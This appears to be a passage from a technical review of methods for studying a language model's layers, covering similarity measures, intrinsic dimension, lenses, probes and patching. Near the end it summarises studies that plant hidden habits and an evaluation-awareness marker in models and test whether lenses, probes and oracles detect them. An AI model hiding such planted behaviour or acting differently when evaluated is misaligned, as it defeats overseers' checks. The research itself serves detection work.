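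Outliers can create a block with sharper edges. In the example above, the CKA between layers A and B rises from 0 to 0.997 if both layers gain a coordinate that equals 10 for the first text and 0 for the others. Massive activations could have this effect across many consecutive layers. In Llama 2 7B, for example, a heatmap that mixes affected and ordinary tokens might show a single block between layers 2 and 31. Lad and colleagues used only the last token of each text, which avoids the starting token.

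Comparing layers on too few texts can make them all look alike. With 128 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, two layers of unrelated random noise have a standard CKA score of about 0.97. Lad and colleagues, who worked in batches of 128, used an unbiased version of the score that corrects for this.

The choice of layers to plot can also create apparent boundaries. Suppose similarity falls by 3% with each layer of distance, so there is no real boundary. A heatmap of layers 2, 4, 6, 20, 22 and 24 would still show two blocks, because scores within each block are at least 0.89 and scores between them are at most 0.65. Even spacing avoids this problem, but plotting only every eighth layer can make a change spread over six layers look like a single jump.

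Different measures can also give different results for the same two layers. Suppose each activation is the sum of a vector of length 10 that is the same for every text and a vector of length 1 that depends on the text. If a layer replaces the text-dependent vector with one perpendicular to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.99. CKA subtracts the shared vector first, so it could fall almost to 0.

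### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within it. Points along a tangled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if PCA needs many components to describe the whole tangle. The usual estimators rely on distances to near neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$, which gives

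$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$th nearest neighbour. If the 32nd neighbour is 41% further away than the 16th, the dimension is about 2. If it is only 5% further away, the dimension is about 14.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024) applied a refined version of this estimator to five 32-layer models. They ran passages of 20 words or punctuation marks from three collections of text and used the activation at the last token. The estimated dimension was on the order of 10, and it peaked partway through every model. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, smaller peak usually appeared near the end.

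Two comparisons suggest that the main peak reflects something the models learned. It was absent in an untrained model and largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the text, so neither random initialisation nor word frequencies alone can explain it.

Probes also became worse at recovering sentence length from around the start of the peak, while probes for word order and for whether a sentence made sense approached their best scores within it. In OPT-6.7B, where the peak came late, these changes came late too. This is fairly good evidence that the dimension and the probe results reflect the same process.

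Cheng and colleagues also compared layers with a measure called information imbalance. It takes each text's nearest neighbour in layer A and finds that neighbour's rank by distance in layer B:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N}\times(\text{average rank in } B)$$

With 1,000 texts, an average rank of 50 gives 0.1, and unrelated layers give about 1. Texts that were nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer. Of the three other similarity measures the researchers tried, only CKA gave interpretable results that broadly agreed with this one.

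They describe the peak as a phase transition rather than gradual refinement, but the evidence for sharp edges is weaker than the evidence for the peak itself. They mark the end of the peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, where the curve stops steepening and begins to level off. Every smooth hump has such a point. A bell curve centred on layer 13 with a standard deviation of 5 would "end" at layer 18, even though nothing abrupt happens there.

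Models that predicted text better tended to have earlier peaks, with a correlation of 0.65 between the layer where the peak began and the model's average prediction error. This result is only suggestive because it is based on 15 combinations of five models and three text collections, which aren't independent.

### Entropy and the usefulness of middle layers

Entropy measures how evenly activations spread over different directions. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, calculated it for the tokens within a prompt, mostly using this version:

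$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the $i$th principal direction, without centring. If two directions have equal shares, the entropy is 0.69. If the shares are 90% and 10%, it is 0.33.

In Pythia, a family of models trained to predict the next token, entropy fell markedly in the middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, had a flatter curve than Pythia. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture had a similar dip, so Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training models to predict what comes next.

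A dip in entropy and a peak in dimension can occur at similar depths without contradiction because the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues estimated dimension across the last tokens of many passages, using only near neighbours. Skean and colleagues measured entropy across the tokens of one prompt, where a few dominant directions can determine the result. If one token's vector has a squared length far above the rest, entropy can be low even though the other tokens vary in many ways.

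Massive activations might therefore explain part of the dip. If 100 token activations are perpendicular and each has length 10, their entropy is 4.6. Increasing the first token's length to 1,000 reduces the entropy to 0.1. Skean and colleagues found that the dip was much stronger in the residual stream than in the outputs of the attention and MLP components. This is consistent with a few large values that enter early and persist, but also with other explanations. Recalculating the entropy without the affected tokens would help distinguish between these explanations.

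For their other main result, they turned texts into vectors using each layer in turn and tested the vectors on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best intermediate layer, often near the middle of the network, beat the last one by 2 to 16 percentage points on average. This is useful for choosing a layer for such tasks, but it doesn't locate a boundary between stages, because usefulness could rise and fall smoothly across layers.

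### Four stages from deleting and swapping layers

Deleting a layer tests how much the output depends on it, whereas similarity and dimension describe the activations. Lad and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, leaving the residual stream unchanged at that point, and in a second experiment they swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models they tested kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

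Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Changing the middle layers did much less damage. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that deleting any layer except the first hardly affected predictions, so the evidence that the first layer is distinct looks stronger than the evidence for the last few.

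Tolerance of swaps doesn't necessarily mean that two layers do the same work. Call the layers' updates $f$ and $g$. Swapping the layers changes the result by

$$\big[g(h+f(h))-g(h)\big]-\big[f(h+g(h))-f(h)\big]$$

Both brackets are small if neither update changes much of what the other layer uses, so the layers could perform quite different tasks and still pass the test. Later layers may also be tolerant partly because the relative size of updates shrinks with depth.

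Lad and colleagues combined these results with several other measurements to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combines the tokens of a word or name | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Probes for the meaning of ambiguous words do best near the middle |
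| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber the promoting ones |

The researchers classified each MLP neuron by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises a few logits, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the model and became rarer in roughly the last 10% of layers.

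Evidence for the last stage comes from an experiment in which researchers ran each of five neighbouring layers twice. The model's predictions became more confident when these layers came from its second half. Repeating layers about 80–90% of the way through the model also improved some benchmark scores. Both results suggest that late layers sharpen an existing prediction, but they don't show where the sharpening starts.

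Lad and colleagues placed the boundary between the second and third stages partly by using the logit lens. The lens's predictions were very uncertain until about the middle of the network and then became steadily more confident. But the lens is unreliable in early layers, so some of this change may come from the lens rather than the model. Lad and colleagues accept that their boundaries are approximate, that one layer can do the work of several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

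### The change in the middle of Llama-3-8B

Doimo, Serra and colleagues looked for boundaries between stages in how activations cluster (*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2024). They gave models 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The models answered with no examples in the prompt, with up to five examples, or after fine-tuning on similar questions.

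The researchers' clustering method finds density peaks, places where activations are packed more tightly than in their surroundings. It merges two peaks when the density between them isn't significantly lower than at the peaks. They therefore didn't have to choose the number of clusters.

In Llama-3-8B, three measurements changed at around layer 17 of 32. Intrinsic dimension peaked near layer 16 and then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was about 14 with no examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. With examples, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20. The share of activations that clearly belonged to one cluster also dropped.

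The clusters had different contents before and after this change. The researchers measured how well the clusters matched the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. With five examples, clusters in the early layers matched the subjects with a score of 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. In the later layers of the fine-tuned model, clusters matched the answer letters with a score of about 0.25. With examples instead of fine-tuning, that score stayed below 0.05, except in the much larger Llama-3-70B, where it reached 0.35–0.40.

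The experimental design may account for part of this pattern. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject. If these matched the subject of the question being asked, every five-example prompt on chemistry contained the same five examples. This shared text could have produced clusters by subject even if the model represented the subject no more clearly than before. The model also has to output one of four letters, so it isn't surprising that late activations form fewer groups.

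Three measurements changing together are better evidence of a boundary than one changing alone, even though all three depend on distances between the same activations. In Llama-2-7B, the other measurements changed without a peak in dimension, so this kind of transition doesn't require a peak. The main plots average each pair of neighbouring layers, so they are less suitable for judging how sharp the change is.

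### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses Jacobian lens readings to set the boundaries between stages. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the middle region runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In one example, the prompt was "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model counted as asked, while the lens in the middle layers showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

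The late boundary, where the readings switch to the next token, seems more reliable than the early one because the lens crosses only a few layers there. The early boundary, where readings change from noise to recognisable concepts, could instead be the depth at which the lens starts to work. This is a serious possibility because, in other models, the R-lens showed relevant concepts at much earlier layers than the Jacobian lens did.

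Gurnee and colleagues also run a test that doesn't rely on the lens. It uses mixtures of two countries' embeddings, with 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. They warn that artefacts may affect the boundaries and that subsampling makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens reads in the middle region, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This supports the idea that these representations have a distinct role, whether they emerge abruptly or gradually.

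### Languages that separate, mix and separate again

Plots of the same texts in several languages often show one cluster per language in the early layers, a mixture in the middle and separate clusters again near the end. This pattern alone doesn't establish that the model translates everything into a common language and then translates the answer back.

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) gave two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, reasoning and mathematics questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. They compared activations at the last token position in each layer. The cosine similarity between activations for the same question in two languages rose, levelled off in the middle layers and fell towards the final layers. For different questions in the same language, it fell and then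 rose. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots were consistent with these curves.

The researchers call the three parts conceptualisation, reasoning and textualisation. The similarity curves don't fully support these labels. They show that content increasingly determines where an activation lies, but not that the middle layers reason. Shao and colleagues also describe some late-middle layers as "idle" because the activations before and after them have a cosine similarity above 95%. A layer can add quite a lot and still seem idle by this measure, since an update perpendicular to the activation and 30% as long would leave a similarity of 96%.

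The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) suggests a similar pattern in multilingual models, where correlations between languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then declined.

Activations can still encode a text's language in layers where the plot mixes the languages together. Suppose the distance between English and Chinese texts stays at 4 in every layer, while the spread between topics along another direction goes from 1 to 20 and back to 1. A two-dimensional plot would show two language clusters, then one long cloud in which the languages are hard to tell apart, then two clusters again, even though a probe could identify the language equally well in every layer.

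The logit lens adds a different kind of evidence. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to three Llama-2 models, whose training data were 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" (flower). The researchers chose words that were single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could compare the probabilities directly. These are the phases they found in the 80-layer model:

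| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

English also came before Chinese when the model had to fill in a missing word. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of Chinese and English rose together. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it could have shown the Chinese word at too early a layer.

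On a two-dimensional map of English and Chinese words, the path of each activation passes through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The map repeats the logit lens result in another form rather than separately confirming it, because its distances between activations and words came from logit lens probabilities, and every distance between two activations was set to the same value.

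The lens can show English words even when the model isn't working in English. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for the concept of a flower and another for language, and the unembedding rows are (1.2, 1) for "flower" and (1, −1) for its Chinese equivalent. A middle-layer activation of (5, 0) favours neither language, but "flower" scores 6 and the Chinese word 5. If a later layer shifts the activation to (5, −3), "flower" scores 3 and the Chinese word 8. The English word comes first in the middle layers because its row has a slightly larger concept coordinate.

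Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use concepts that are biased towards English. They measured how closely the activations line up with token directions in general, relative to how closely tokens line up with one another. This figure was only about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so much of the activation lay in directions that the lens largely misses. The later finding that swapping English lens vectors in Claude can change a Chinese answer fits their conclusion, since the English words would then mark concepts that the model also uses in other languages.

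### Stages and gradual change

Converting the boundaries to percentages shows how far the studies agree:

| Study | Model | Measure | Main changes, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | 16 models | Neuron types and logit lens | About 50% and 90% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four 32-layer models | Intrinsic dimension | About 20% and 63% |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | Intrinsic dimension | About 53% and 72% |
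| Doimo and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Dimension and clusters | About 53% |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Logit lens | 50% and 88% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | About 38% and 92% |

Three of the studies place a change about 90% of the way through the layers, where the model shifts to predicting the next token. Several also place one near the middle. But Lad and Wendler both read the middle layers through the final unembedding, so their agreement could partly reflect a shared limitation. The two studies of intrinsic dimension both include Llama-3-8B but give different boundaries, because one marks the edges of a peak and the other marks the sharp change just after it. The two studies also used different inputs.

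The main alternative to stages is iterative inference, the idea that each layer slightly improves the same prediction. Middle layers can be deleted or swapped with limited damage, which fits this idea well. Lad and colleagues suggest that the two ideas can be combined, with gradual refinement inside each stage. That is reasonable, but it makes stages harder to test, because a model with overlapping stages and gradual boundaries may look much like one with no stages.

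Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that neuron outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, an output that means "France" at layer 10 probably means something similar at layer 25. This counts against the idea that each stage encodes concepts in its own way. A block in a heatmap would then indicate a change in which concepts are active more than a change in how the model encodes them.

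The finding is compatible with a weaker kind of stage, in which layers perform different tasks using the same directions. For example, early layers could identify a country, middle layers could retrieve its capital and late layers could choose the word. The finding also makes it more reasonable to classify neurons by their effect through the final unembedding, as Lad and colleagues did.

On current evidence, the first layer and last few layers seem to work differently from the rest. Some change near the middle is also common, but its exact depth depends on the model, the task and the measure. None of these studies shows that the change generally happens within one or two layers.

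### How to test a boundary

A test should compare pairs of layers that are the same distance apart, because similarity falls with distance even when there are no stages. Let $S(\ell,\ell+k)$ be the CKA between two layers $k$ apart. For a proposed boundary, calculate

$$B=\overline{S}_{\text{same side}}-\overline{S}_{\text{across}}$$

where the first term averages nearby pairs on the same side of the boundary and the second averages pairs that straddle it. Suppose the boundary is between layers 16 and 17, $k$ is 2, and the test covers layers 11 to 22. If the eight same-side pairs average 0.94 and the two pairs across the boundary average 0.75, $B$ is 0.19. For the random walk with equal steps, $B$ is about −0.004, even though its heatmap has a large bright area.

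The calculation needs every layer, and the published heatmap should show them all, equally spaced. The calculation should leave out extreme tokens, but it is worth repeating with them included to see whether they create the boundary.

The next step is to calculate $B$ for null data. Random walks with the real step lengths test whether uneven growth explains the result. An untrained model tests the effect of the architecture, and shuffled text tests whether the boundary depends on meaningful input. If the researcher searched all 31 possible boundaries in a 32-layer model for the largest $B$, each null dataset needs the same search.

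Resampling whole texts shows how precisely the boundary can be located. If its best position varies between layers 13 and 19 across samples, the result is a range of seven layers. The boundary should also appear in held-out texts of another kind, because a multiple-choice test can create a late stage that doesn't appear with ordinary prose.

A second measure is most informative if it can fail for different reasons from the first. CKA and intrinsic dimension both use distances between activations, so an outlier can affect both. Deleting or patching layers instead tests how the model's output changes. If the proposed boundary at layer 16 is real, swapping layers 15 and 18 should do more damage than swapping layers 11 and 14 or layers 19 and 22, since those pairs are equally far apart but each lies on one side of the boundary. Measuring the size of each layer's update would help to rule out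 the possibility that one pair does more damage because its updates are larger.

Finally, the test needs to include models from more than one family and use the same rule to choose the boundary in each. OPT-6.7B has the same number of layers as the other four models in Cheng and colleagues' study, but its dimension peak starts about ten layers later. Copying the boundary from one of those models to OPT at the same percentage of depth would put it in the wrong place.

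## Choosing a method and reconciling results that disagree

The right method depends on the claim the figure has to support. A probe can support the claim that a model represents a sentence's tense by layer 10, but patching is needed to support the claim that the model uses it there.

| Method | Question it answers | Main false positive | Main false negative | Cheapest decisive check | Labels and computation |
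|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Along which directions do activations vary most? | A smooth path that random steps would also produce | A property along a direction with little variance | Put null data through the same steps | No labels; one run per text |
| t-SNE and UMAP | Which activations are near neighbours? | Weak clusters drawn as islands | Real clusters merged by the settings or a few central points | Measure separation in the full space | No labels; one run per text, then several plots with different seeds |
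| Lenses | Which words does an activation favour? | Common words, or an answer the model has not computed yet | Information with no one-token name, or in other coordinates | Look for the same words on unrelated prompts | No labels; no fitting for the logit lens, about 66 million tokens for a tuned lens, thousands of backward passes per prompt for a Jacobian lens |
| Probes | Can a classifier recover a chosen property? | A shortcut such as text length | Nonlinear encoding, or too few examples | Predict the label from the shortcut alone | Hundreds or thousands of labels; one run per text and a small classifier per layer |
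| Patching | Does replacing an activation change the output? | Damage, or a normally dormant pathway | A backup component or second copy | Patch from an unrelated prompt | Matched prompts with known answers; one run per layer and position, or three passes to estimate them all |

### Reading results that disagree

Imagine a 32-layer model that completes prompts such as "Lyon is a city on the continent of". A researcher gets four results, all from the last token:

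- A linear probe identifies the continent from layer 8 onward.
- Patching the output of one layer at a time changes the answer only at layers 12 to 18.
- The logit lens ranks the right continent first from layer 25.
- A PCA plot of layer 16 shows no separation between continents.

All four results could be correct. The probe result means the activation at layer 8 contains something that predicts the continent. This might be the continent itself or only the language of the city's name. Spanish names are common in both Europe and South America, so testing the probe only on cities with Spanish names would remove much of the language clue.

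The patching result means that layers 12 to 18 add something that affects the answer. If the model also relied on what layer 8 added, we would expect patching layer 8 to have an effect. But layers 8 to 11 might each add the same information, in which case replacing one layer's output would leave the other copies in place. Replacing the whole activation after layer 11 would replace all of them at once. These two tests separate the main explanations:

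| Explanation | Probe at layer 8 on Spanish names | Replacing the whole activation after layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the early information, which has several copies | Works | Changes the answer |
| The early information is about the continent, but the model doesn't use it | Works | No effect |
| The probe detects the language of the name | Fails | Probably no effect |

Something like the second explanation held in an image model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. By the middle layers, a probe could recover the count with over 90% accuracy from the token that the model uses for its answer. Patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers, perhaps because attention was still adding information from the rest of the image before then. Patching the tokens for the objects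 could change the count in the middle layers, even though probes did poorly on them there. In the final layers, probes did well on these tokens but patching them had no effect.

The late lens result also has two explanations. The model may not turn the continent into a word until about layer 25, or the word may be there earlier in coordinates that the logit lens decodes incorrectly. A Jacobian lens on layers 18 to 24 would help to decide between them. A tuned lens is less suitable for finding the layer where the answer first appears, because it can show an answer before the model has computed it, but it is useful for checking comparisons. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that rare words reach their final prediction later than common ones in five Pythia models. Both lenses showed the delay, and the tuned lens's estimate of it was 0.73 to 1.25 times the logit lens's.

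The PCA result rules out the least. Suppose the average positions of two continents' points are 6 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each continent. A cut halfway between them would classify 99.9% of the points correctly. But the variance along that direction is only 10, so if two other directions have variances of 100 and 50, the two-dimensional plot will leave it out.

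Real disagreements between methods can be just as large. In the multimodal model Chameleon-7B, a probe distinguishing images from text was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) places the main causal effect at layer 5. Because the probe is equally accurate at every layer, it can't show which one to patch. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found the clearest geometric structure for the size of numbers at layer 23, but patching along the size direction had 4.07 times the effect of a control at layer 5 and only 1.22 times at layer 23.

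Two kinds of intervention can also disagree. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), adding a probe's direction to the activations never changed the model's behaviour, while replacing whole activations (patching) did at certain layers. The model may therefore use something in the activation that the probe's direction doesn't capture. Results are also hard to interpret when patching has little or no effect at any layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports almost no effect from patching single layers of LLaMA-2 13B, but doesn't conclude that the process is spread over many layers. Showing that would require patching several layers together, among other tests.

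Nadaf (2026) provides the closest real case to a late lens reading in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which tested 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To steer each model, Nadaf took the average activation on prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average on prompts without them, and added the difference to new activations. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens showed correct answers only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens hardly ever placed the answer in its top ten.

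That comparison somewhat favoured steering. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens had to show it as the next token. A tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 such gaps, but this version could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it couldn't undo a rotation. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The other five might be real decoding failures, or the answer might not have been present before steering.

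Agreement between methods needs checking too. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe for gender-associated wording did best at layer 5, and that patching had its largest effect in layers 0 to 7. But the patching effect, measured as KL divergence, fell only from about 6.5 in those layers to 5.4 at layer 22. Because the effect varied so little across layers, a probe that did best at layer 15 would have seemed to agree with it almost as well.

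### Why some models miscount letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) used probes, the logit lens and patching together to investigate why some language models can't count the letters in a word. The study covered 12 models from 2024: two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama (3.2 3B and 3.1 8B), with and without instruction tuning.

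A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The base models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly. Instruction-tuned models reached about 40% accuracy.

| Method | Where | Finding | What it would have missed alone |
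|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the word's last token | Most layers, all models | Over 80% accuracy for the letter count | Whether the count reaches the answer |
| Probe at the prompt's last token | All layers of Qwen2.5-3B | Below 80% | Why accuracy is lower there |
| Logit lens | Last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B, last layer of Llama-3.2-3B | The wrong answer pulls further ahead of the right one | The count at the word's position |
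| Patching attention heads | Middle to late layers | Many small effects, mostly under 5%, and no head that clearly carries the count | That probes can recover the count even when the answer is wrong |

The researchers conclude that the models compute the right count and that late components then suppress it. They estimate that in Qwen2.5-3B the second-to-last layer's MLP suppresses the right answer by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the suppression comes from the last MLP, at about 7.5 points.

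The evidence for early encoding is fairly good. No word appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising whole words. But they could have used the last token, which different words can share, or the word's length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. A baseline that used only these two clues would show how much of the 80% they explain.

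The evidence for late suppression is weaker. The lens analysis covers only prompts that the model got wrong, and it measures the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right answer. On such prompts, this gap always ends above zero. It can also grow while the right answer becomes more likely. Suppose the last layer raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 25% and that of the wrong answer from 10% to 60%. The gap grows from 5 to 35 percentage points, although the right answer becomes five times as likely.

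The patching analysis used a different set of prompts because it kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt. It also gave larger effects more weight in the average. If one prompt has an effect of 0.5 and nine each have an effect of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.095, but this method gives 0.29. One Qwen2.5-3B head had a consistently negative effect of 10–15%, which Datta and colleagues cite as support for late suppression. They place this head in layer 32, which they call the final layer, but the model has 36 layers.

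A direct test would be to remove the last MLP's output and see whether accuracy on new words rises. The three answers are equally common, so if the removal only changed which answer the model gives by default, accuracy would still be 33%. Accuracy well above that would be good evidence that the MLP had been suppressing a usable count.

### Comparisons on models with known answers

Nobody knows which algorithm these models use to count letters, so the study can't show which method was right. Some researchers therefore build models whose workings they know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes doing this by compiling a simple program directly into a model's weights or by training a model to follow a chosen algorithm.

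Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a model with a known circuit for the task of completing a sentence with the right name (IOI). A circuit is the set of components and connections that perform a task. They then tested how well several methods could find its connections, and applied the same methods to ordinary models:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, error (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, error |
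|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The error measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the poor result. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can misjudge connections that work together.

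Integrated gradients average the gradient over several steps between the two activations, which helps with the thresholds that ordinary attribution patching misses. For a neuron with output $\max(0, s-1)$, the average gradient as $s$ rises from 0 to 3 is 2/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the true change of 2.

Approximations don't always work, though. *Failure by Interference* (2025) found that they produced poor circuits on a task about closing brackets, and used exact patching instead. The errors in the last two columns of the table are also an imperfect test, because a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared the output of four methods on 14 tasks and found that scores of this kind can favour the worse of two circuits.

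When these methods fail, they mostly miss real connections. On 16 constructed circuits, missed connections made up 72–81% of the errors of the three methods tested in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). The absence of a connection from a circuit diagram is therefore weaker evidence than its presence. Combining methods seems to help, as it was among the most effective strategies in a competition based on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

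Mueller and colleagues also tested whether principal components isolate concepts better than an activation's original coordinates. They tried to change which continent Gemma-2 2B associated with a city without changing the city's other properties. Averaged over layers, this worked 66% of the time with selected coordinates and 63% with selected principal components. Directions trained for the purpose reached 75%. Principal components are convenient for plotting, but these results give no reason to treat them as the model's own concepts.

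Similarity scores can stay high even when a model has lost a whole circuit. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The average similarity between corresponding layers, measured by CKA, was 0.92. Accuracy on a task about which year comes later fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%, but accuracy on the name task fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between two names. The CKA scores were computed on children's stories rather than prompts for either task, so they were unlikely to reveal this difference.

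Other researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check which methods can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried four methods on these models: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

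The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the habit into the model. Oracles identified it 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The ranking of training methods also changed with the habit and the method of inspection. A lens that finds a planted habit in one model may therefore miss the same habit in a model trained differently. The study doesn't establish whether lenses or oracles are better, because the lens scores were counts of words chosen with knowledge of the habit, while the oracle test required an investigator to guess the habit.

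*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* comes closer to a direct contest. It tested how well each method could predict whether Qwen3.5-27B would produce a planted marker. These are the AUROC scores just before the model began to reason, for the best version of each method:

| Benchmark | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
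| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

Each of the three methods scored highest on one of the first three benchmarks, and none did much better than chance on the fourth. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of 10 probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, better than all three methods.

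A direction can also be a poor detector and still control the behaviour. One such direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than chance. Yet adding it at several layers raised the marker's frequency on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%.

No method performs best often enough in these studies to be a safe default, so an important claim needs to be tested with at least two, such as probing and patching, on the same prompts and token positions.

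### What a figure needs to state

A figure should name the exact model because even models that give similar answers can reach them differently. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate Fidelity* that one model's answers to yes-or-no questions typically accounted for 72% of the variation in another's. When they removed one sentence at a time from the prompt, the effects on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other.

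A causal check needs its own control. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), patching the last third of Qwen2.5-14B's layers repaired 42.3% of failed examples, but random patches repaired 20.5%.

The table below applies the full list to one published figure, the plot in Datta and colleagues' study that shows the wrong answer pulling ahead in the last layers:

| A figure should state | What the letter-counting figure provides |
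|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B |
| Texts | About 100 prompts, all answered wrongly |
| Token position | Not in the caption; presumably the last token of the prompt |
| Capture point | Before attention and before the MLP in each layer, plus the final state (given in the methods) |
| Scaling | Normalised, apparently with each layer's own normalisation instead of the final one |
| Fit | None, because the logit lens has nothing to train |
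| Seeds | No account in the caption of how the researchers drew the 100 prompts |
| Layers omitted | None mentioned; a reader can check the axis for gaps |
| Baselines | No curve for prompts answered correctly |
| Held-out result | No repeat on a second set of prompts |
| Causal check | Patching in a separate figure, on prompts selected differently |

A reader should also check whether the vertical axis shows a difference in logits, as stated in the caption, or a difference in probabilities, as described in the text. The probability difference can jump in the last layers even when the logits change steadily.

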